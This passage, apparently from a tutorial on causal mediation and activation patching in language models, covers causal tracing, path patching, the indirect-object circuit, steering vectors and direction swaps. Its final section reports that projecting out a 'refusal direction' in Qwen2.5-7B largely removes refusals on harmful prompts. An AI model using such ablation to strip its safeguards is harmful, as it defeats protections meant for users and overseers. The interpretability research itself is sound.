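
Clamping h to 0 in the clean run lowers the score by 3, because it also removes the point that h contributes directly. Clamping g to 0 lowers it by 3 as well, because that removes k's contribution too. To isolate the 2 points, the later head must receive the contrast value of h while everything else receives the clean value. This takes two runs:

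1. Run the clean prompt with h clamped to 0, and record what the later head writes. It writes g = 1.
2. Run the clean prompt again with h left at 1, and clamp g to 1. The score is now 2, which is 2 lower than the clean score.

*Path patching*, which the next section covers, applies this idea to real models. Each step clamps a whole variable. This doesn't contradict the proof, because the proof concerns experiments on people whose type is hidden, where nobody can carry a value from a person's treated state into the same person's untreated state. In a language model, the prompt takes the place of the type, and the researcher can rerun it.

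Subtraction would also have worked here because this example is linear. h adds 3 points to the score in total and 1 point directly, which leaves 2. Avin and colleagues mention linear models as an exception to their result. If the score contains products of h and g, subtraction generally fails, but the two runs still give the effect they define. The drawback is that the second run combines h = 1 with a later head that behaves as if h were 0, a state the model never produces by itself.

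### Which mediator

Epidemiologists have to guess the causal graph. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, points out that a model's computation graph is already the full causal graph from input to output. But the graph doesn't show which parts to treat as units. A mediator could be a neuron, a head, a direction, an entire layer or any group of these.

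A large mediated share is no guide to the choice. The whole residual stream after a layer, taken at every position, has a share of 100% for every behaviour. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about treating the entire computation graph as one mediator. They propose four criteria that pull against each other:

- **Sparsity:** the mediator uses as little of the model as possible.
- **Generality:** it accounts for the behaviour on a wide range of inputs.
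- **Selectivity:** it accounts for that behaviour and little else.
- **Faithfulness:** the explanation stays true to what the original model does.

The whole stream is perfectly faithful, but it is neither sparse nor selective. Mueller and colleagues report that researchers commonly measure faithfulness but rarely generality, which requires carefully chosen examples from outside the original data. Few measure selectivity, because they assume, without testing it, that selectivity follows from faithfulness and sparsity.

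The right balance also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to explain a behaviour needs a mediator that people can understand. Someone who already has a hypothesis needs to know whether clamping the mediator changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts. They can test a direction that has no obvious meaning by itself. For editing a model, results on the final task matter most.

A claim that a concept mediates a behavior also needs evidence beyond the clamp. Mueller and colleagues ask whether a model that refuses a request does so because of an internal concept of toxicity or because of something that accompanies it, such as the mention of a demographic group. A clamp can establish that a certain vector mediates the refusal. Consistency holds exactly for that vector, because the later layers respond to its value in the same way however it was set. Consistency is not guaranteed for the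 concept of toxicity, because many different vectors might count as the same level of toxicity and have different effects on the answer.

### Which prompts and which outcome

Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 how much the remaining choices could change a result. Researchers at the time often created the contrast run by adding random noise to the vectors of key tokens, with a spread about three times that of ordinary token vectors. They could instead replace the tokens with similar ones, for example replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum".

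Zhang and Nanda first compared the two methods on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored clean MLP outputs at the last token of the subject, usually in five neighbouring layers at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts. With token replacement, the peak was barely noticeable. Across different numbers of restored layers, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But token replacement gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model, and Zhang and Nanda didn't conclude that noise always exaggerates the effect.

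Zhang and Nanda then studied the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had identified the important heads. *Name movers* copy the correct name to the output, and *negative name movers* lower its score. *Duplicate-token heads* detect that a name has occurred before. *S-inhibition heads* direct the name movers' attention away from the subject. Zhang and Nanda denoised one head at a time over 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads.

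| Contrast | Outcome measure | Name movers | Negative name movers | Duplicate-token heads | S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | Probability | 1 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Noise | Probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| Token replacement | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 4 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 1 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 4 |

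With probability as the outcome, the choice of contrast affected the count for all four of these types, but not for the *induction heads*, a fifth type that looks up what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. With logit difference, the choice affected only the count of duplicate-token heads. Token replacement missed both duplicate-token heads because the role-swapped sentence also repeats a name. Noise detected one of them, but with probability as the outcome, it made another head that detects repeated names look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise had disrupted the head by putting the model in an unnatural state.

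Probability can miss components that work against the answer, because the correct name is already unlikely in the contrast run and its probability has little room to fall. Suppose the model chose only between the two names and the contrast run had a logit difference of −3.56, which gives the correct name a probability of 2.8%. A head that adds 1 to the logit difference raises this to 7.2%, a gain of 4.4 percentage points, while a head that subtracts 1 lowers it to 1.0%, a loss of 1.7 points. The two effects are equal and opposite on the logit scale, which is one reason Zhang and Nanda recommended logit difference.

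Logit difference also does not detect a head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, even if that head is the reason the model outputs a name at all. The measure therefore suits claims about how the model selects between the two names, but not claims about how it predicts that a name comes next. It also requires a second answer for comparison. Adding noise doesn't provide one, so Zhang and Nanda had to take it from the token-replacement prompts.

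None of the four combinations detected more than one of the three name movers. Even with a good contrast and outcome measure, clamping a single head can miss most of a mechanism.

The prompts also limit how far the claim generalizes. GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of the factual prompts correctly, and the indirect-object sentences come from a small set of templates. Each clamped run gives an exact result for its own pair, but the average is an estimate for any wider class of prompts. To make a claim about how a model recalls facts in general, a researcher needs a representative sample of facts and phrasings.

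### Measuring the mediator without setting it

Researchers who only measure a model's mediator, as they would in a human patient, again need the assumptions that human studies require. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024), a causal study of how well language models comprehend text, therefore lists positivity, consistency and no confounding among its requirements.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, combined an intervention with this kind of measurement. They gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions with four answers and a fifth option to abstain. The *margin* on a question is the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. To make a steering vector, they took the model's average activations on 25 questions with a large margin and subtracted its average activations on 25 questions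 with a small margin. They then added or subtracted this vector at various strengths while the model answered 500 other questions.

The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering. At the strongest settings, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Since the researchers set the steering themselves, this is sound evidence that the vector affects abstention.

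They next asked how steering changes abstention, using regressions with two mediators. The mediators were the change in margin and a "policy shift", the change in how likely the model was to abstain at a given level of confidence. One set of regressions estimated how steering strength affects each mediator (a₁ and a₂). Another estimated how the mediators and steering affect the log-odds of abstaining (b₁, b₂ and a direct effect). Each indirect effect is the product of a mediator's two coefficients, such as a₁ × b₁.

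| Effect of steering on the log-odds of abstaining | Estimate | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Total | −0.82 | 100% |
| Through the change in margin | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |

The parts add up to −1.09, or about 132% of the total. They don't match the total because the two come from separately fitted equations. Kumaran and colleagues instead attribute the mismatch to the nonlinear log-odds scale and consider the relative sizes still meaningful. But effects from clamped runs can add up to the total even on a nonlinear scale, as the log-odds definitions of Ban and colleagues show.

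A more serious difficulty is that the first mediator, the change in the margin, nearly determines the outcome once the unsteered margin is known. The model always gave its most probable answer, so it abstained when the steered margin, which is the unsteered margin plus this change, fell below zero. Steering therefore has essentially no way to alter abstention without altering the margin, and the direct effect of −0.32 can't be a separate route through the model. It more likely reflects the form of the regression, which leaves out the unsteered margin.

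Kumaran and colleagues state that their analysis assumes no unmeasured confounding between steering and abstention, and that confidence shifts before the decision. They compared each question with itself, which removes stable differences between questions but not other things that steering changes. Because they chose the questions for the vector partly by confidence in abstaining, the vector might include a simple tendency to pick option 5. That tendency would change the margin and the answer together, and the whole effect would appear in the regression as an effect of confidence. The regression also assumes that the mediators don't interact with steering or with each other. A researcher could measure those interactions with four clamped runs.

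A clamp could test the claim more directly. The experiment would steer at layer 31, where the effect was strongest, and set an internal confidence signal in a later layer back to its unsteered value. One candidate for that signal is the output of a linear probe on the layer 37 activations, which accounted for 58% of the variance in the model's confidence on the same kind of question without the option to abstain. If the clamp cancelled most of the change in abstention, the effect would depend on that signal. Steering must have worked mainly through another path if abstention still shifted as much as before.

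## Clamping layers, components and paths

That test would clamp one signal in a later layer. Clamping the entire layer would not show whether the model uses a confidence signal, because it would cancel the effect of steering either way. A clamp can locate a computation only if it leaves some other paths open.

### A whole layer always has a share of 100%

Let R be the residual stream after some layer, at every token position. The later layers have no other input, so the output is a function of R alone, Y = F(R). If the two prompts have the same number of tokens, a researcher can put the clean R into the contrast run. The later layers then compute F(R(clean)), which is the clean output.

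Denoising the whole stream therefore gives Y₀₁ = Y₁₁, and noising it gives Y₁₀ = Y₀₀. Both indirect effects equal the total effect, and the direct effects and the interaction are zero. This holds after every layer, and would hold even in a model with random weights. So clamping all of layer 15 can't show that layer 15 recalls a fact, because the same experiment would support the same conclusion about every other layer.

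One remedy is to clamp only some positions. The role-swapped prompts about Mary and John differ in one word, the name before "gave". Before the first layer, clamping the stream at that word turns one prompt into the other, so the name's position has a share of 100% and the final word, "to", has a share of 0%. After the last layer, the shares are reversed, because the model computes its answer from the final position alone. Attention heads move the information between positions in the layers where the shares change.

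The other remedy is to clamp only what a layer adds to the residual stream, such as its MLP output. This leaves the stream's earlier contents and the layer's attention output unclamped, so the effect depends on what that MLP contributes.

### How information gets round a clamp

Suppose a researcher noises the output of one MLP at the second "John". Information about the name can still reach the answer in three ways:

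- **The skip connection.** The old stream passes around the MLP and carries everything that earlier layers wrote.
- **Other components of the same layer.** The layer's attention heads add their own outputs to the stream.
- **Other positions.** Heads in earlier layers may already have copied the name's information to later words. Later heads compute keys and values from the streams at those words too.

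Clamping the entire stream at "John" blocks the first two routes but not the third. If the clamp comes after layer 8, heads up to that layer have already used the unclamped keys and values.

For example, suppose the answer depends on a sum of 6 units. Earlier layers write 3 of them at "John", the MLP there adds 1, and heads have already carried the other 2 to the final word. Noising the MLP removes 17% of the effect, and noising the whole stream at "John" removes 67%. Neither figure measures how much information about the name is at that position.

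A large share can mislead too, because a component's output depends on earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Putting the neuron's clean value into a run on random words fully restores the answer. Restoring only the head's output does nothing, since the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising therefore finds only the neuron, even though the circuit also needs the head. Noising finds both.

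### Causal tracing and the claim about middle layers

*Causal tracing* is the best-known attempt to locate a computation by position and component. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters). They used 1,000 prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model correctly completes with "Seattle".

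They made the contrast run by adding random noise to the token vectors of the subject, "Space Needle". This lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points by their calculation. They then restored one clean vector at a time, at one position after one layer. This is denoising, so their "indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect.

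| Restored activations | Position | Largest average effect (points) | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after one layer | Last token of subject | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last token of subject | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last token of subject | 1.6 | 9% |

Large effects near the end of the prompt were unsurprising, since the model must have the answer there before it can output it. The new finding was the peak at the subject's last token, around layer 15. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers together. The peak for MLPs is centred on layer 17, but since the restored window runs from layer 13 to 22, the result supports a claim about middle layers, not about layer 17 specifically.

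Meng and colleagues also tested whether the restored stream acted through the MLPs. They recorded the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in the noisy run, then restored the stream at that token in one layer while holding the MLP outputs at their recorded values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers worked almost as well as before. Freezing attention the same way produced no such difference between layers. This suggests that middle-layer MLPs turn a representation of the subject into facts about it, and that attention later carries those facts to the end of the prompt. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeated both experiments on Google's Gemma-2-2B and found the largest gap between freezing MLPs and freezing attention in layers 3 to 10.

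The method's results depend on the choice of contrast run, which is a weakness. As the previous section described, noise produced a much higher peak than replacing the subject with a similar one. Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with several forms of noise, provided the noise was strong enough. The traced layer can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing three prompts that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris led to layers 16, 12 and 20. This is a small sample, but the variation is a reason not to read much into a single layer.

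### Why tracing doesn't predict where editing works

Meng and colleagues checked their account by editing the model's weights with a method called ROME, which treats an MLP's output matrix as a lookup table from subjects to facts. For example, ROME changes the matrix slightly so that the vector for "Space Needle" retrieves a vector that leads to "Paris".

In a test of 7,500 false facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on essentially all the original prompts and 96.4% of paraphrases. The true answer was still more probable for 75.4% of prompts about similar subjects, compared with 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, close to where the tracing effect had peaked. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that the facts were stored there.

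The agreement was between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing effect with edit success for each of 652 facts that the 28-layer model GPT-J reproduced correctly. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a large tracing effect there. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and near zero at most other layers.

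They also used regressions to predict how far an edit raised the probability of the new answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer they tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. But this can't fully account for the small gain, because the result was similar for other measures of success, other editing methods and GPT-2 XL.

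Hase and colleagues then made the editing task more like tracing. They tried erasing the known fact, strengthening it, and forcing the model to produce it from a noisy subject. Forcing gave the best match, but even then the tracing effect explained only about 3% more of the variance than the layer did.

They think tracing and editing test different things. Tracing shows where the model carries a fact when it answers a prompt, while editing shows where changing its weights can make it answer differently. An edit at one layer might override information that other layers have accumulated. This is the distinction between mediation and steering from the first section. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm a traced location, and the mismatch doesn't refute the tracing result.

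More recent evidence fits this reading. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. In both models, two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing, so a faulty trace probably did not cause the mismatch in Dream. Finding the layers where edits work therefore requires testing the candidates directly.

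### Path patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that an ordinary clamp can't distinguish two arrangements. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B also takes A's output as input and strengthens or weakens the result.

*Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the indirect-object task, separates these cases. The researcher chooses a *sender*, such as an early head, and a *receiver*. The receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream. (A head compares queries with keys to decide where to look, and it collects information from the values.) Wang and colleagues used the sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt and a sentence with three unrelated names as the contrast:

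1. Run both prompts and record the output of every head.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Give the sender its contrast value and freeze all other heads at their clean values.
3. During that run, save the value that the receiver would compute from its changed input.
4. Run the clean prompt once more with the sender back at its clean value. Overwrite only the receiver with the saved value, and let everything after it recompute.

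The effect of the path is the fall in logit difference from the original clean run to the last run. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through another head. Because the rest of the model is clean, the procedure is a form of noising, and the effect includes any interaction between the path and the rest of the model.

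Wang and colleagues let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute in step 2, so a route from the sender through several MLPs to the receiver still counts as "direct". Suppose a head writes 1 to the stream, which causes an MLP to write another 2, and the logit difference is their sum. The head's direct effect is 3 if the MLP recomputes and 1 if the researcher freezes it.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, instead treated each MLP as a separate component, so a direct path to the logits excluded all later MLPs. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a number above 32. Their contrast prompts changed the starting year to one ending in 01.

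With this definition, the strongest direct effects came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head. Further path patching showed that six other heads provided input to the MLP in layer 8. If Hanna and colleagues had let the MLPs recompute, the heads' effects through the MLPs would have counted as direct, and the MLPs that do the comparison would not have appeared as separate steps.

The choice also limits what the indirect-object study can explain. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues replaced the output of any one MLP after the first layer with its average, but it could no longer do the task when they replaced the outputs of all these MLPs together. The MLPs therefore contribute something that a description in terms of heads leaves out.

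### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used the final stream as the receiver and found the heads that directly affect the logits. They then made the inputs of those heads the receivers and repeated the process. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | What the heads do on "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" |
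|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to "went", the word that followed the first, and also signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At "to", collect this signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
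| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At "to", lower the logits of the names they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Largely replace the name movers when a researcher disables them |

Path patching is one of several sources of evidence for the name movers. Their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated from the weights what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For all three name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

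For the next step back, Wang and colleagues chose the name movers' queries as the receiver, because the values seemed only to carry names and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to reflect which name repeats. Four earlier heads, the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect through the queries. Patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from altered sentences. They used ordinary activation patching here because name movers in later layers depend on those in earlier layers, and path patching would ignore that dependence. The table shows the resulting logit differences:

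| Signal about the name | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone made the model prefer "John", but reversing the name signal alone did not. The two signals contribute almost independently, and 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name approximates the logit difference with an average error of 7% of its original value. Each signal is 1 if original and −1 if reversed, and the name signal is 0 for an unrelated name.

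The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching their outputs with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers did about as well on this test, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete.

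Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same main steps in the larger GPT-2 medium, also with recomputed MLPs. One head, the negative name mover, behaved differently. In GPT-2 medium, it attends only to the second "John" and lowers that name's score, which helps the model. Of all the heads, it had the largest effect on the logit difference.

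### Freezing attention patterns

Researchers can also freeze part of a head's computation. The output of a head at position i is

sum over positions j of [attention weight from i to j] × [fixed matrix] × [normalised stream at j].

An upstream change can alter an attention head's output by changing the attention weights, through the queries and keys, or by changing the content that the head collects, through the values. Freezing the attention weights from the clean run removes the first route. The output then depends linearly on the normalised stream, so the contributions of upstream components add up exactly.

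Freezing attention would hide the most important step in the indirect-object circuit. Suppose a name mover head raises each name's logit by 10 times its attention to that name. In the clean run, it attends to "Mary" with weight 0.6 and "John" with weight 0.1, which adds 5 to the logit difference. If patching the S-inhibition heads changes both weights to 0.35, the contribution falls to 0. With frozen attention, it would stay at 5, and the S-inhibition heads would appear to have no effect through this name mover.

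Freezing attention weights can also make a head copy the wrong content, because it combines one prompt's attention with the other prompt's words. If the contrast prompt swaps "Mary" and "John", a name mover with attention weights frozen from the clean prompt attends to the position where "Mary" was and copies "John".

Freezing attention suits a narrower claim about what information a head passes on, given where it attends. Comparing the attention weights in the two runs shows whether this restriction matters. If the weights are nearly the same, freezing them changes little. If they differ, it's worth measuring the effect with and without freezing, because the difference shows how much of the effect depends on the change in attention.

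### Freezing the normalisation factor

Normalisation gives every component another way to affect the output. GPT-2 subtracts the mean from the stream's vector and divides the result by a factor that grows with the vector's spread. It then applies a fixed linear transformation. Apart from constants, the final logit difference is

(stream's coordinate in the Mary-minus-John direction) / (normalisation factor).

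Removing one component's output can change the factor, which rescales every other component's contribution. Suppose the coordinate is 8 and the factor is 2, so the logit difference is 8/2 = 4. One head supplies 4 of the 8 units, and removing it lowers the factor to 1.6. The logit difference becomes 4/1.6 = 2.5, a drop of 1.5. If the researcher freezes the factor at 2, the logit difference drops by 2, which is the head's contribution to the original sum.

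Freezing therefore removes the rescaling and measures only what the head writes in the relevant direction. The approximation is good if the clamp barely changes the factor, but it fails when a component works mainly by changing the factor. For example, removing a component that writes a large vector with no coordinate in the Mary-minus-John direction might lower the factor from 2 to 1.6. The logit difference would then rise from 4 to 5, but with a frozen factor the measured effect would be zero.

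## Clamping a single direction

A layer or head carries many kinds of information at once, so clamping it doesn't show which kind mattered. A claim about a concept such as refusal usually concerns one direction, and the clamp that tests it changes only the activation's coordinate along that direction.

### The coordinate swap and its complement

Let h be an activation in the run that receives the clamp, h* the activation at the same place in the paired run (the *donor*), and u a unit vector. The coordinate swap replaces h with

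h′ = h + (u·h* − u·h)u.

The bracket is the difference between the two coordinates. Because u has length 1, the new coordinate is u·h*. The components perpendicular to u don't change.

The *complementary swap* keeps the recipient's coordinate and takes everything else, the *remainder*, from the donor:

h″ = h* − (u·h* − u·h)u.

For example, let u = (0.6, 0.8), and let h = (2, 1) in the contrast run and h* = (1, 8) in the clean run. Their coordinates on u are 2 and 7, so the coordinate swap adds 5u = (3, 4) to h and gives (5, 5). The complementary swap subtracts (3, 4) from h* and gives (−2, 4). In two dimensions, the remainder is one number, the coordinate on the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6), which is −1 in the contrast run and 4 in the clean run.

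To see why a mediation claim needs both swaps, let z be the coordinate on u and let r be the perpendicular coordinate plus 3. Both are then 2 in the contrast run and 7 in the clean run. The table shows the score under four rules that the later layers might follow.

| Score | Contrast run | Coordinate swap | Complementary swap | Clean run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z | 2 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Larger of z and r | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
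| Smaller of z and r | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| r | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Swapping the coordinate alone recovers 100% of the effect under either of the top two rules. But if the score is the larger of z and r, the remainder can also produce the whole effect, so the model doesn't need the coordinate. Under either of the bottom two rules, swapping the coordinate alone recovers none of the effect, even though the model needs the coordinate if the score is the smaller of z and r. The complementary swap distinguishes the two rules in each pair.

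If the clamp covers the stream at every position, the table's columns are the four runs that define the direct and indirect effects. The coordinate is the mediator and the remainder is the bypass, so the complementary swap into the contrast run creates the same state as noising the coordinate in the clean run. If the clamp covers only some positions, the two interventions create different states, because the unclamped positions still hold information from the contrast prompt in the first and from the clean prompt in the second.

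### Steering, projection and feature clamps

Three other interventions also act on a direction, but they don't use a value from a paired run.

**Adding a steering vector** replaces h with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α sets the strength. The coordinate moves by the same amount whatever its starting value. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that researchers usually have to search for a suitable α for each vector because results are sensitive to it. An α chosen because it works is weak evidence of how far the coordinate moves between ordinary prompts.

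**Projecting the direction out** replaces h with h − (u·h)u, which sets the coordinate to zero. This tests whether the output depends on the coordinate having its usual value instead of zero. In the example above, projection moves the clean coordinate from 7 to 0 rather than to the contrast value of 2.

**Clamping a feature** changes the strength of one feature, a learned direction in a sparse autoencoder. The encoder computes the strength of each feature. The decoder then reconstructs the model's activations by multiplying each strength by its feature's direction and adding the results, plus a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active at a time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest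 with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The reconstruction misses part of the activation, and this omission could itself change the output if a researcher inserted the edited reconstruction into the model. Templeton and colleagues avoided this by splitting the activation into its reconstruction and an error term, changing one feature in the reconstruction, and adding the original error back. This changes the activation by (new strength − old strength) × (feature's direction).

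A feature's strength can differ from the coordinate on its direction, because feature directions can overlap. If another active feature has strength 4 and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with u, it adds 2 to the coordinate on u. A coordinate swap also transfers that contribution, while a feature clamp leaves it unchanged. A researcher can test mediation by clamping the feature to its strength in the donor run. Templeton and colleagues were instead testing steering, and usually needed strengths outside the observed range, such as ten times the observed maximum for a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

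| Intervention | Coordinate on u | What a large effect shows |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10u to the contrast run | 2 → 12 | Moving along u can control the output |
| Project u out of the clean run | 7 → 0 | The clean output needs the coordinate to differ from zero |
| Raise a feature with direction u from 1 to 20 in the contrast run | 2 → 21 | The feature can control the output |
| Swap the clean coordinate into the contrast run | 2 → 7 | The natural change is sufficient for the effect with a contrast remainder |
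| Swap the contrast coordinate into the clean run | 7 → 2 | The natural change is necessary for the effect with a clean remainder |

### Authority in prompts that contradict the model's knowledge

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) studied prompts that contradict a fact the model knows. A high-authority prompt might state "The grass is definitely purple", while the paired low-authority prompt calls this "an unverified rumor". Both prompts then ask for the colour of grass. The outcome is how often the model scores the prompt's colour highest among twelve colours.

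The authority direction in each layer was the average activation at the last token over 200 high-authority prompts minus the average over 200 low-authority prompts. The stated colour was correct in these prompts, so the direction could not simply reflect which side wins a conflict.

In Qwen2.5-7B, adding four times the difference vector at one layer raised the rate of following a low-authority prompt from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the vector lowered the rate for high-authority prompts from 90% to 6%. This 84-point drop is larger than the 76-point gap that the change in wording produces without steering.

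Shih and colleagues then swapped coordinates between the members of 400 conflicting pairs. A swap at one layer had a smaller effect, so they repeated it at eight layers in a single run, always with values from the unedited donor run. The clamp covered only the last token, so heads in later layers could still read the original wording at earlier positions.

The paper's main measure, *gap closure*, adds the rise in low-authority prompts to the fall in high-authority prompts, then divides the sum by the natural gap. Complete mediation in both directions would give 200%. Halving gap closure gives the average share of the gap closed per swap, which is easier to compare with other mediated shares.

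| Model | Gap closure (95% interval) | Average share per swap | Ratio to strongest covariance-matched control | Ratio to strongest spectrum-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% (61–75%) | 34% | about 7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% (48–64%) | 28% | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30% (25–37%) | 15% | 2.2 | only marginally larger |

For Qwen, the paper also lists a ratio of 18 between the authority direction and the strongest covariance-matched control. This is inconsistent with its figures of 0.35 for the authority direction and at most 0.049 for the controls, which are the figures used in the table.

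Swaps along purely random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control. If two activations differ by a vector of length L in a space of n dimensions, their coordinates on a random direction typically differ by about L/√n. With 3,600 dimensions, roughly the width of Qwen2.5-7B, that is L/60. A random swap therefore barely changes the activation, so the output would stay the same even if the model were sensitive to many directions.

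The matched controls are directions along which activations vary. A covariance-matched control is the difference between two real activations, with its authority component removed. A spectrum-matched control is a random combination of the activations' main directions of variation, weighted toward those with more variation, also with the authority component removed. In Llama, the strongest control of this kind had more than 80% of the authority direction's effect, so the case that the effect is specific to authority is much stronger for Qwen.

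Swapping more directions increased the share but weakened the evidence for specificity. On 24 held-out subjects, the average share in Qwen rose from 33% with one direction per layer to 69% with two and 84% with four. Shih and colleagues then fitted new sets of directions to shuffled authority labels. Pairs fitted to shuffled labels did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 trials, and sets of four did at least as well as the real set in 66 of 99. A control for a group of directions therefore needs the same number of dimensions and the same fitting procedure.

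An average over the two swaps can also hide a difference between them. In another experiment, the questions asked what objects are made of, and the inserted values came from colour prompts of the opposite authority. Inserting low-authority values into high-authority prompts lowered the average probability of the prompt's answer from 0.600 to 0.349, while inserting high-authority values into low-authority prompts raised it from 0.029 to 0.173. Those changes are 44% and 25% of the natural gap, so the coordinate mattered more when the rest of the state came from a high-authority prompt.

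The direction did not transfer well between tasks. On the questions about materials, a direction learned from the same task closed 57% of the gap, compared with 9% for one learned from colours. For facts about states and countries, a direction learned on one set ranked high-authority prompts above low-authority ones at least 99.5% of the time on the other, but swapping along it changed the answers very little at any layer. Shih and colleagues swapped only one layer at a time in that test, so swapping at several layers might still have had an effect.

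### Refusal and sycophancy

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, studied two directions in Qwen2.5-7B. Their refusal direction is the average layer 15 activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Projecting it out at every prompt position in that layer lowered the average log-odds of refusing from 4.94 to −4.06 on 64 harmful prompts. Refusal therefore depends on the activation's component along this direction being far enough from zero, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless prompts passes through that component.

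They also tested whether restoring the coordinate could repair a damaged model. They ranked the connections before layer 15 by how much each helped rebuild the refusal coordinate after projection, then gave the top 3,000 their values from a run that projected out the refusal direction at every layer.

| Condition | Average log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.94 |
| 3,000 selected connections disabled | −9.73 |
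| Matched random connections disabled | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Selected connections disabled, layer 15 coordinate restored | 4.10 |
| Selected connections disabled, complete layer 15 state restored | 4.94 |

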